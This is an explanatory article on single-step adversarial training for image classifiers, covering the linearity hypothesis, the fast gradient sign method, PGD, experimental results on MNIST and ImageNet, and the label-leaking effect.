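# Single-step adversarial training: its basis in the linearity hypothesis and its failure modes

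## Adversarial examples, the linearity hypothesis and the fast gradient sign method

Single-step adversarial training is a method for making neural networks, mostly image classifiers, harder to fool. It trains the network on images with small alterations that cause mistakes, and it finds each alteration with one gradient computation, which keeps the amount of computation low. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed the method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They explained why such alterations exist with the linearity hypothesis, which holds that networks respond almost linearly to their inputs, so tiny changes across many thousands of input dimensions can add up to a large change in the output.

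### Terms

A classifier takes an input, here an image represented as a list of n numbers, scores each of a fixed set of classes, and outputs the class with the highest score. The scores depend on parameters θ, or weights, which are adjusted during training. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on input x when the correct label is y, and it increases as the probability assigned to the correct class falls. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ and changes θ slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes this gradient, also computes the input gradient ∇ₓL. Each entry of ∇ₓL is the rate at which the loss would rise if the corresponding input value increased while the weights stayed fixed.

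An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The size of the change is usually measured by the max norm ‖δ‖∞, the largest change to any single input value. The cap on this norm is the budget, ε. A budget of 8/255 lets every colour value in an image change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The max norm doesn't limit how many pixels change, as Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*. It is also a convention rather than a measure of what people see. Tanay and Griffin (2016) note in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that a change of ε in one corner pixel has the same max norm as a change of ε across the whole picture, though nobody would see the two as equally large.

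Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under a specified attack and perturbation budget. A white-box attack uses the target model's parameters and so can compute its gradients, while a black-box attack has no access to either. A transfer attack is a black-box attack that computes the perturbation on one model and applies it to another.

### Rare pockets or linear behaviour

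Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and found such examples with a computationally intensive search. For an image x and a wrong label l, they wanted the smallest perturbation r that makes the network classify x + r as l while every pixel stays in its valid range. They approximated it by minimising c|r| + loss(x + r, l) with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, and repeating the minimisation for different values of c. The search succeeded on every network they studied. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% of them correctly classified, so the direction of the change matters far more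 than its size.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets" of the input space. These pockets would be too rare to appear in a test set but dense, like the rational numbers among the reals, so nearly every image would be close to one. Strong non-linearity in deep networks was thought to make this possible. The analogy does not explain why training would produce such an odd function.

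Goodfellow and colleagues started instead from the simplest model there is, a weighted sum w·x. Add a perturbation η to the input and the sum becomes

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

The perturbation η = ε sign(w) raises a linear model's output as far as the per-input budget ε allows. Each entry of η is +ε where the weight is positive and −ε where it is negative, so each input contributes ε times the absolute size of its weight and nothing cancels. With n inputs and a mean absolute weight of m, the output rises by εmn. This shift grows in proportion to n, even though ε does not depend on n.

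A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for networks that classify photographs, has n = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input values. If the mean weight size m is 0.01 and the budget ε is one grey level, 1/255, the attack shifts the weighted sum by 0.01 × 150,528 / 255, or about 5.9. If the weighted sum is the log-odds of a two-class model, that shift is enough to reduce a 95% probability to about 5%. Random noise that moves each value up or down by ε with equal probability has much less effect, because the contributions mostly cancel. Their sum has a mean of zero and, if all weights have size m, a standard deviation of εm√n, or about 0.015. The attack moves the output roughly 388 times as far as noise of the same size typically does, which is why a model can withstand the noise but fail under the attack.

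Tanay and Griffin object that a large shift does not necessarily change the classifier's answer. If the weights and pixels keep their distributions as n grows, w·x also grows in proportion to n, so the ratio between signal and perturbation stays the same. They tested this by enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation, which gives about 51 times as many inputs. They trained a linear support vector machine on each version and found the perturbation size at which it misclassified 99% of the test digits. Measured as Euclidean length, this was 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, but both come to about 0.16 per pixel, so the extra dimensions barely helped the attacker.

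The disagreement is about how well the weights align with the images. Enlarging the digits preserves this alignment, because each new pixel is roughly a copy of its neighbours. If the signs of the weights had no relation to the image, w·x would be a sum of terms that mostly cancel, and it would grow only like √n, while the effect of the attack would still grow in proportion to n. In the example above, with pixels between 0 and 1, w·x would then typically be no larger than 0.01 × √150,528, about 3.9, so a shift of 5.9 would usually change its sign. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved a result of this kind for networks with random weights. With d inputs and an input vector of length √d, the output has size about 1, and one gradient step of length about 1 flips its sign with high probability.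 The alignment in trained networks is presumably somewhere between these two cases, but neither argument determines how strong it is.

Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples. Their images were 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that was either all black or all white. The trained classifier gave nearly equal weight to every pixel in the right half and ignored the left. An image reaches the decision boundary only when its right half is turned grey, and a person would also place that image between the two classes. This disproves the 2014 claim, as stated, that linear behaviour in high dimensions is sufficient for adversarial examples. A weaker claim still holds. When a model spreads its weight over many inputs in a pattern that people don't see as the difference between the classes, linearity lets an attacker add up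 the effects of small changes to those inputs. In 2020, Machado and colleagues still found no fully accepted explanation of adversarial images.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that people design them to behave almost linearly. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, and a maxout unit returns the largest of several linear functions. Designers chose such units because nearly linear functions are easy to optimise. For the same reason, they tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly in the near-linear middle of the curve. If ease of training comes from linearity, a fast attack on linear models ought to damage deep ones too.

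### The fast gradient sign method

That attack is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. Close to x, the loss is approximately

L(θ, x + η, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + η·∇ₓL(θ, x, y),

which is the earlier problem with the input gradient in the place of w. The best perturbation within the budget therefore has the same form, and the adversarial example is

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The fast gradient sign method changes every input value with a non-zero gradient by exactly ε. It computes only one gradient per image, whereas the L-BFGS search runs a full optimisation for each one.

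For logistic regression, the standard linear model for two classes, FGSM finds the most harmful perturbation within the budget. With labels y = ±1, the loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), where b is a constant. The loss depends on x only through w·x, so its gradient is always a positive multiple of −yw, and the signs stay the same throughout the step. The worst-case loss is log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))), where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. In a deep network, the gradient at x gives the slope only at x. If the slope changes during the step, some of the signs may become wrong before the step ends, and the loss may rise by less than a linear approximation predicts, or even fall.

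Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on undefended models. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A softmax classifier is logistic regression extended to more than two classes, and an RBF network responds strongly only near particular points in the input space.

| Undefended model | Test data | ε | Error under FGSM | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s against 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not reported |
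| Softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The budgets are not comparable across datasets. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the way from black to white and plainly visible. The paper justifies so large a value on the grounds that the digits are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them. The CIFAR-10 figure refers to preprocessed data with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so 0.1 is not a tenth of the pixel range. In the paper's demonstration on a photograph, a perturbation the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image changed the classification made by GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time.

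The linearity hypothesis predicts high error rates under a linear attack, but these are indirect evidence, because a long step can land in the wrong class even if the linear approximation was poor for most of the way. Two other observations in the same paper are more direct evidence on whether adversarial examples come from linearity or lie in fine pockets. First, Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the ten class scores for one MNIST image as ε varied along the FGSM direction. The scores were piecewise linear, and the wrong answers held over a wide range of ε, whereas fine pockets would have shown up as isolated spots. Second, they tested a softmax classifier and an RBF network on adversarial examples made for a maxout network. On examples that both the softmax classifier and the maxout network misclassified, the two predicted the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The equivalent figure for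 the RBF network was 54.3%. A deep network that fails in the same way as a linear one probably behaves linearly to a large extent, though the paper does not claim that this accounts for every mistake.

### The training objective and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. Robust training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

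E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where the maximum runs over all perturbations δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and E is the average over the data. The maximum inside the brackets is the inner maximisation: for each image, find the allowed perturbation with the highest loss. The outer problem is ordinary training on whatever the inner search returns. FGSM is a one-step attempt at the inner problem, and training on FGSM examples puts that attempt in the place of the true maximum.

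Projected gradient descent (PGD) spends more computation on the same search. It repeats

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ),

with a step size α smaller than the budget and a fresh gradient at each new point xᵗ. The projection Π returns the result to the allowed region, which in the max norm just means clipping each value that has strayed more than ε from the original. PGD-10 takes ten such steps. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255 inside a budget of 8/255, starting from a random point in the region. They argue from experiments that PGD handles the inner problem well in practice.

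PGD with a single step of size ε from the original image is FGSM. If the loss were linear within the budget, PGD would end at the same point as FGSM after taking enough steps to reach the edge, so any advantage it has over FGSM comes from curvature in the loss. A single step can still do a lot of damage to an undefended network. At ε = 0.3, on pixel values from 0 to 1, FGSM reduced the accuracy of an MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues from 99.2% to 6.4%.

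### Counting the linear regions

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so we can count exactly how many linear pieces an attack crosses. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, gave an algorithm that follows the straight line between two inputs and finds, layer by layer, each point where a unit switches on or off. Between neighbouring switch points, the network is a linear function plus a constant. They drew lines from MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images to FGSM examples that the network classified differently, and divided the number of pieces on each line by its length. They then did the same for random perturbations of equal size.

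The FGSM lines crossed many pieces, usually more than the random lines did. For a normally trained network, the median ratio was 1.36, with an interquartile range of 0.99 to 1.76. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that this falsified the core assumption of the linearity hypothesis, which they took to be that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie in the same linear region.

That assumption is stronger than the hypothesis needs, as they go on to concede, and the 2014 plot of class scores already showed several linear pieces along the line. A function with many pieces can still be nearly linear if its slope changes only slightly between them, and the number of pieces doesn't measure the size of those changes. The random networks of Bubeck and colleagues include ReLU networks whose gradient jumps at very short distances, yet the gradient hardly changes over the distance the attack covers,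 so one step succeeds.

Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore also measured the sharpness, by comparing the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each piece along the line. The average difference was more than 250%. This is much stronger evidence against the hypothesis than the count of pieces, because it shows that the gradient does not stay roughly the same throughout the step.

The published average of 250% still doesn't determine how well the attack works, because the gain from a step depends only on the part of the gradient that points along the step. Suppose the 250% means that the change in the gradient is 2.5 times as long as the original gradient. If the signs of that change are unrelated to the signs of the step, most of it cancels, as random noise did. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 inputs and gradient entries of equal size, the change would alter the predicted gain by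 about 2.5/√3,072, or under 5%. If the change points against the step, it wipes out the gain. The average does not distinguish between these cases. Montanari and Wu (2022) rely on the same distinction in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*. They prove that a single gradient step succeeds on random networks of any width, and their proof needs approximate linearity only along the gradient direction, not throughout the neighbourhood.

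The region counts also cannot show whether bends are linked to failed attacks, because every FGSM example in the comparison had changed the network's answer. The length of the step probably matters more. Mądry and colleagues report that the loss is often linear enough at small perturbation budgets for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD, but not at large ones.

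## Training on single-step examples: the method and its first results

Training on adversarial examples was already a known remedy in 2013. Szegedy and colleagues had mixed them into the training data and seen a modest regularising effect, meaning that the network made slightly fewer mistakes on unseen images. But the method took a lot of computation because each example needed its own L-BFGS search. It also needed new examples throughout training, because a perturbation that fools the network now may not fool it once the weights have changed.

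The linearity hypothesis suggested a faster way to generate adversarial examples for training. If a linear perturbation can fool the network, finding it takes only one gradient per image, so training can use new examples at every step. Ordinary training runs one forward and backward pass per image. FGSM adds one more pass, so training takes about twice as long, while seven-step PGD adds seven, so training takes about eight times as long.

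Goodfellow and colleagues also had a reason to expect deep networks to benefit from adversarial training. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so it cannot be flat around each training image and still produce different outputs for different images. A network with a hidden layer can represent such a function if it has enough units. This guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

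The shortcut works only while the loss is nearly linear within the budget, because otherwise the attack is weak. Ordinary training may produce networks like that, but training on FGSM examples changes the network. It can reduce the loss at the attacked point either by making the loss low everywhere within the budget or by curving the loss so that the single step ends at a harmless point. Suppose that, at a distance t along the FGSM direction, the loss has risen by gt − ct²/2, where g is the slope at the image and c is the curvature. With c = 0, a full step of length ε raises the loss by gε, the most possible along that line. With c = 2g/ε, the full step does not raise the loss at all, although a step of half the length would have raised it by gε/4. The attacked image then adds no more to the training loss than the clean image does, yet a harmful perturbation still exists nearby. *Adversarial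 Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) argues similarly, about defences tested only with single-step attacks, that a less linear model resists such attacks better without necessarily generalising better.

### Logistic regression, where the attack is exact

FGSM finds the true worst case for logistic regression, so we can work out exactly what training on its examples does. The margin of an image is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the model is right, and softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ).

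The attack lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, whatever the image and whichever class it belongs to. The worst-case loss is therefore

softplus(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)).

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, give the same expression. The 2014 paper instead has softplus(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)). The two agree for y = +1, but for y = −1 the 2014 version becomes softplus(w·x + b − ε‖w‖₁), in which larger weights reduce the loss instead of increasing it. Galloway and colleagues trace the error to a missing label in the sign of the input gradient, which the 2014 paper gives as −sign(w) instead of −y sign(w). The error does not affect FGSM, which takes the label into account through the loss.

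The term ε‖w‖₁ looks like L1 weight decay, a standard technique that adds λ‖w‖₁ to the training loss to keep the weights small, but the adversarial term sits inside the softplus. If the clean margin stays fixed, the worst-case loss rises with ‖w‖₁ at a rate of ε times σ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Under L1 weight decay, the rate is λ for every image. When ε‖w‖₁ is 2, the adversarial rate is 0.73ε for an image with a clean margin of 1 but about 0.0025ε for an image with a margin of 8, so the adversarial term does very little to shrink the weights on the second image.

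If every image keeps a positive margin after the worst perturbation, multiplying w and b by ten multiplies those margins by ten and brings the loss closer to zero. Unlike weight decay, adversarial training doesn't penalize this growth. For data of this kind, Feng and Paudice prove that adversarial training by gradient descent with any constant step size turns w towards the direction with the largest worst-case margin relative to the length of w, whereas ordinary training tends towards the direction with the largest margin on the unperturbed data.

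When no choice of weights keeps all the margins positive, the penalty cannot fade for every image. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that in this case adversarial training would simply worsen underfitting. Galloway and colleagues found that this happens on the 2014 paper's example, MNIST 3s against 7s with ε = 0.25. For much of training, the model stayed in the nearly linear part of the softplus, where the adversarial term acts like L1 weight decay with λ = ε. The weights shrank and the training loss rose. The final model correctly classified about 96% of clean test images and 71% under FGSM. FGSM is exact for a linear model, so the other 29% had no positive margin left. Galloway and colleagues conclude that the penalty does not disappear by itself. Their result fits the exception in the 2014 paper, but it also means that the paper's main contrast with weight decay does not hold for its own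 linear example at this ε.

In a rough comparison drawn from experiments by Galloway and colleagues, L1 weight decay with λ = 3.25 gave a 43% error rate under FGSM at about 4% clean error, against about 29% for FGSM training at a similar clean error. A much heavier penalty, λ = 32, reduced the FGSM error to 25%, though they do not give its clean error. They still preferred weight decay, in its L2 form, which penalises the Euclidean length of the weights. Setting a handful of well-chosen pixels to their maximum reduced the FGSM-trained model's accuracy to chance, while the L2 model resisted both this attack and FGSM reasonably well. The max-norm limit used in FGSM training excludes such large changes to single pixels, so the training gives no protection against them.

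Whether the penalty fades also depends on the loss. With squared error, as in linear regression, the worst-case loss is (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖₁)², which has no flat region where the penalty would fade. Ribeiro (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, shows that adversarial training can then be equivalent to the Lasso or to ridge regression, which penalise the absolute and the squared weights respectively. The equivalence holds when there are more data points than parameters, the inputs are symmetric around zero and ε has a suitable value.

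### The objective for deep networks

For deep networks, Goodfellow and colleagues minimised a mixture of the clean and the adversarial loss:

αL(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)L(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y).

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses α = 0.5 in all its experiments, without searching for a better value. Each training step computes the input gradient on the current network, uses the signs of that gradient to create adversarial images, and then updates the weights to reduce the average of the losses on the clean and adversarial images.

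The second loss depends on θ in two ways, because the weights determine both the network's output and the adversarial image x′. By the chain rule, its full gradient is

∇_θL(θ, x′, y) + (∂x′/∂θ)ᵀ∇ₓL(θ, x′, y).

The second term describes how the attack changes with the weights. With FGSM, this term vanishes because the sign function is constant except at zero, where it jumps. Its derivative is therefore zero or undefined, and a very small change in θ normally leaves x′ unchanged. Each update thus treats the adversarial image as fixed. A larger change in θ can flip the sign of an entry in the input gradient and shift the corresponding pixel by 2ε, but the update does not account for such jumps.

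This omission is harmless if the attack finds the true maximum. By Danskin's theorem, when a single perturbation gives the highest loss, the gradient of that highest loss with respect to θ is just the first term. FGSM is not guaranteed to find the maximum on a deep network, so the missing term may matter. Goodfellow and colleagues tried attacks with a useful derivative, such as small rotations of the input or steps along the gradient itself rather than its sign. The regularising effect was much weaker, and they suggest this may be because these examples were easier to classify.

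Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, had more success with the missing term. Their method, FAST-BAT, also replaces the sign step with a step along the gradient, clips the result to the budget and computes how the clipped perturbation changes with θ. Only pixels strictly inside their limits contribute to the extra term, because a pixel at its limit stays there when the weights change slightly. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, FAST-BAT reached 45.2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard, fixed set of strong attacks, compared with 41.9% for single-step sign training from a random starting point. FAST-BAT took 61 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 23 for sign training. It also computed its step from an image that a first gradient step had already perturbed, so the comparison does not show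 how much of the 3.3-percentage-point gain came from the extra term.

### Results on MNIST

The main 2014 experiments used maxout networks with dropout, a regularisation method that randomly switches off units during training. With 240 units per layer, training on the mixed objective reduced the clean test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. This difference of ten images in a test set of 10,000 is too small to be strong evidence by itself.

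Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged each layer to 1,600 units. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had a test error of 1.14%. With adversarial training, the error on clean validation images levelled off while the error on adversarial ones was still changing, so they used the adversarial error to decide when to stop training. They then retrained the network on all 60,000 training images with five different random seeds. Four runs had a test error of 0.77% and one had 0.83%, an average of 0.782%. This was the best result then reported for networks that ignore the arrangement of the pixels, although it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier 0.79%. The fall from 1.14% is better evidence that adversarial training regularises, since the network misclassified about 36 fewer test images on average and all five runs were well below 1.14%.

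The effect on robustness was far larger, with the error rate under FGSM at ε = 0.25 falling from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the trained network misclassified an adversarial image, its average confidence was 81.4%, so low confidence would not have been a reliable warning of an attack.

As a control, they trained networks on images with added random noise of the same maximum size as the adversarial perturbations. If adversarial training helps only because it exposes the network to altered images, training with noise should help too.

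| Training of the maxout network | Error under FGSM, ε = 0.25 | Mean confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Each pixel moved by +ε or −ε at random | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Uniform noise between −ε and +ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Clean and FGSM images | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Training on noisy images made almost no difference. Random changes mostly cancel, so many noisy images are no harder to classify than the originals. FGSM instead selects a perturbation from the same set that makes the image hard to classify. The controls therefore show that the direction of the training perturbation matters, but not whether the network resists harmful directions in general, because it was tested with the same attack that produced the training examples.

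A network can meet such an objective without becoming robust in the intended way. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this in a side experiment that applied the perturbation to the hidden layers instead of the pixels. In networks whose hidden units had no upper limit, training made the activations very large, so a perturbation of fixed size hardly affected them. Pixels have a fixed range, so training cannot enlarge them in the same way, and perturbing the input usually worked better.

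### Scaling up to ImageNet

MNIST is a small and easy dataset. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the method to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using a large image classifier called Inception v3. They trained on clean images for the first 10,000 steps and then repeated the following procedure until about step 150,000:

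1. Take a batch of 32 images and choose 16 of them to attack.
2. For each of the 16, draw a separate budget ε between 0 and 16/255. The draws come from one half of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8/255, so small budgets are more common than large ones.
3. Find the class that the current network considers least likely, y_LL, and compute x′ = x − ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL)). This is the step-LL attack, which makes the least likely class more probable instead of making the true class less probable.
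4. Replace the 16 originals with their adversarial versions and leave the other 16 images clean.
5. Add up the losses, giving each adversarial image a weight of 0.3 and each clean image a weight of 1, divide by the total weight of 20.8, and update the network once.

The adversarial images carry about 23% of the total weight, compared with half in the 2014 objective. The budget ε was randomized because networks trained with one fixed ε became robust only to that value. Every perturbation within 8/255 is also within 16/255, so a network truly robust at the larger budget would also be robust at the smaller one. Networks trained with a fixed budget had apparently learned to handle images at one distance from the original, rather than all images within that distance.

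Kurakin and colleagues mixed clean and adversarial images in each batch because of batch normalisation, which standardises activations with the mean and variance of the current batch. Replacing four of the 32 images in each batch with adversarial ones raised adversarial accuracy at 16/255 from 29.7% to 65.8%, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. Replacing sixteen raised it to 75.4%. Replacing all 32 gave 75.8%, but clean accuracy was then 76.3% instead of 77.6%, so they saw little reason to replace more than half.

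Later work complicates this advice. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found that removing the clean images from ImageNet training with batch normalisation improved robustness by 18.3%. They argued that clean and adversarial images have different statistics, so a single set of estimates fits neither well. Using separate normalisation layers for the two kinds of image also made the network much more robust. According to *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022), the two kinds of image can share statistics as long as each has its own scale and offset. Kurakin and colleagues compared their batch mixtures only on step-LL examples, so their comparison could not have shown a gain against other attacks.

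The main results looked successful. The table gives top-1 accuracy, the share of the 50,000 validation images for which the network's top prediction is correct. The deeper network is Inception v3 with two extra blocks of layers, and the attack is always step-LL.

| Network | Training | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
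| Inception v3 | Adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Deeper network | Ordinary | 78.7% | 33.5% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 31.6% |
| Deeper network | Adversarial | 78.1% | 75.4% | 75.7% | 75.6% | 74.4% |

At a perturbation size of 16/255, adversarial training raised Inception v3's accuracy on single-step examples from 29.5% to 73.9% and lowered its accuracy on clean images by 0.8 percentage points. The deeper network lost 0.6 points on clean images. Kurakin and colleagues also varied layer width and found that wider networks gained more from adversarial training. At twice the normal width, accuracy on single-step examples was close to accuracy on clean images.

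On ImageNet, unlike on MNIST, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that it acts as a regulariser in both cases. A regulariser helps a network that overfits a small dataset. On ImageNet, where even good networks make many mistakes on the training images, it can raise training error by more than it narrows the gap between training and test error.

With ordinary training, both networks are more accurate against step-LL at 16/255 than at 8/255. A worst-case attack could never do less damage with a larger budget, because the larger budget still allows every smaller perturbation. Step-LL always takes the full step, so for some images it must have passed harmful points on the way. The linear approximation was therefore already failing at 16/255 before any adversarial training. The 73.9% is accuracy against step-LL alone, and iterative attacks still defeated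 the same network.

Kurakin and colleagues compared several ways of making the training examples, measuring accuracy under FGSM at 16/255 after 90,000 training steps. An ordinary network scored 36.7%. Training with step-LL gave 72.2%, and stepping towards a random class did about equally well, at 72.5%. Training with FGSM using the network's predicted label instead of the true one gave only 40.0%. Two kinds of random noise gave 32.7% and 31.8%, slightly worse than no defence, which agrees with the MNIST controls. Training with FGSM itself gave the highest accuracy, 83.2%, although the same network classified only 74.9% of clean images correctly.

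## Label leaking: when the perturbation reveals the answer

The FGSM-trained ImageNet network was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. A worst-case attack can never raise accuracy, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged. Kurakin and colleagues named this effect label leaking and traced it to FGSM's use of the true label to compute the perturbation.

### How the label gets into the image

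If the classifier gives class k the score zₖ and the probability pₖ, the usual loss is −log p_y, where y is the true label, and its input gradient is

∇ₓL = Σₖ pₖ∇ₓzₖ − ∇ₓz_y.

The sum is the same whatever the true label is, but the last term depends on the label, so the signs that FGSM adds to the image generally depend on it too. The attacked image therefore contains information about the label that the clean image did not. Training pairs this image with the correct label, so the network can reduce its loss either by recognising the object despite the perturbation or by learning which perturbations go with which labels.

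In a linear model with two classes, y = ±1, the perturbation is −εy sign(w), a fixed pattern for one class and its negative for the other, so the label can be read from the perturbation alone. A non-linear model can exploit this, but the linear model cannot, because its slope is the same everywhere and the pattern always moves its score towards the wrong class.

Suppose each image is a single pixel with value u, measured from mid-grey. In clean images, u is random, lies between −ε/4 and ε/4, and has no connection with the class. Take a network with the score

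f(u) = u(1 − 4u²/ε²),

which predicts +1 when the score is positive and −1 when it is negative. On clean images it is right half the time, like any other classifier.

The score rises with u throughout the clean range. For an image labelled +1, FGSM therefore moves the pixel down by ε, to a value between −1.25ε and −0.75ε. The score changes sign at −ε/2 and is positive throughout this new range, so the network predicts +1. For an image labelled −1, FGSM moves the pixel up by ε, the score becomes negative, and the network predicts −1. The clean pixel value is unrelated to the class, so the network is right on only 50% of clean images, but it is right on 100% of FGSM images.

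A worst-case attack would reduce this network's accuracy to zero. The value −ε/4 is within the budget and gives a negative score for any image labelled +1, and ε/4 likewise gives a positive score for any image labelled −1.

He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, tested whether a deep network can infer labels in this way. They gave CIFAR-10 images random labels, computed the FGSM perturbation for each label and checked whether the network predicted that label. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time. In networks that had suddenly lost their robustness to multi-step attacks during FGSM training, the success rate reached about 40% at a perturbation size of 8/255 and over 90% at 16/255.

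### Definition and measurements

Kurakin and colleagues define an image's label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial version built with the true label but misclassifies a corresponding adversarial version built without it. The clean image is not part of the comparison.

Step-LL can generate the second image in the one-pixel example. With two classes, the least likely class is the one the network doesn't predict. Step-LL therefore moves the pixel away from the predicted class, overshoots as FGSM does, and leaves the prediction unchanged. The network misclassifies half the images under step-LL but classifies those same images correctly under FGSM, so half the labels have leaked.

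Later papers use the term more loosely. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) applies it when accuracy is higher on adversarial images than on clean ones, and *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) when accuracy is higher at larger perturbations than at smaller ones. Neither pattern reliably indicates label leaking as originally defined. A few leaked labels may not raise accuracy above the clean level, and accuracy can rise with ε for other reasons, as it did for the ordinarily trained Inception v3 under step-LL.

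The effect was large on ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues trained two Inception v3 networks for 150,000 steps at the same learning rate and tested each with the attack it was trained on. The table gives top-1 accuracy.

| Attack in training and testing | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Step-LL, no true label | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

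At 8/255, the attack cut the FGSM-trained network's error rate from 23.4% to 11.3%, so at least 6,050 of the 50,000 validation images were misclassified when clean but classified correctly after the attack. The step-LL network's accuracy under attack was below its clean accuracy at every budget. Because the two rows differ in both the training attack and the test attack, they do not show whether the true label matters in training, in testing or in both.

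Kurakin and colleagues then found that the adversarially trained MNIST network of 2014 also leaked labels. It leaked the most, 79 of the 10,000 test labels, at ε = 0.3 on pixel values from 0 to 1. Leaking therefore accounts for less than one percentage point of that network's accuracy under FGSM and almost none of its gain from adversarial training.

The small number is also why nobody had noticed. The error rate was higher on adversarial images than on clean ones at all seven budgets that Kurakin and colleagues list, from 0.05 to 0.5, so the overall figures looked normal. The symptom was also hard to see on MNIST because clean error was about 0.8%, so accuracy under attack could have exceeded clean accuracy by only about 80 images.

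### Replacing the true label

The obvious remedy is to compute the perturbation without the true label. For testing, Kurakin and colleagues recommend FGSM with the network's predicted label. Another option, which needs no label at all, is to maximise the difference between the network's class probabilities for the clean image and for the perturbed one.

They compared several one-step methods for training in an appendix. The table shows accuracy after 90,000 training steps. The test attack in every row is FGSM with the true label.

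| Training attack | Clean | FGSM at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 37.9% |
| Away from the true label (FGSM) | 74.9% | 85.3% |
| Away from the predicted label | 76.4% | 40.9% |
| Towards maximum uncertainty | 76.4% | 59.5% |
| Towards a random class | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| Towards the least likely class (step-LL) | 76.3% | 76.2% |

Kurakin and colleagues recommend the last two methods for training because they give high accuracy on both clean and attacked images. They also tried training with steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed size, instead of along its signs. The resulting networks had only 26.4% and 30.9% accuracy against step-LL at 8/255, depending on the scaling.

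Using the predicted label for FGSM worked surprisingly badly in training. The two versions of FGSM differ only on images that the network misclassifies, because otherwise the predicted label is the true label. For a misclassified image, a step away from the predicted class may move it towards the correct class and so make it easier to classify, but it is not obvious that this could explain a gap of more than 40 points.

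Using the predicted label in testing is only a partial remedy, because it matches the true label on every image that the network classifies correctly when clean. The attack on those images is unchanged, so if FGSM was too weak to fool the network on them, it still is. The predicted label does remove the gains that raised accuracy above the clean level, which came from images the network already misclassified.

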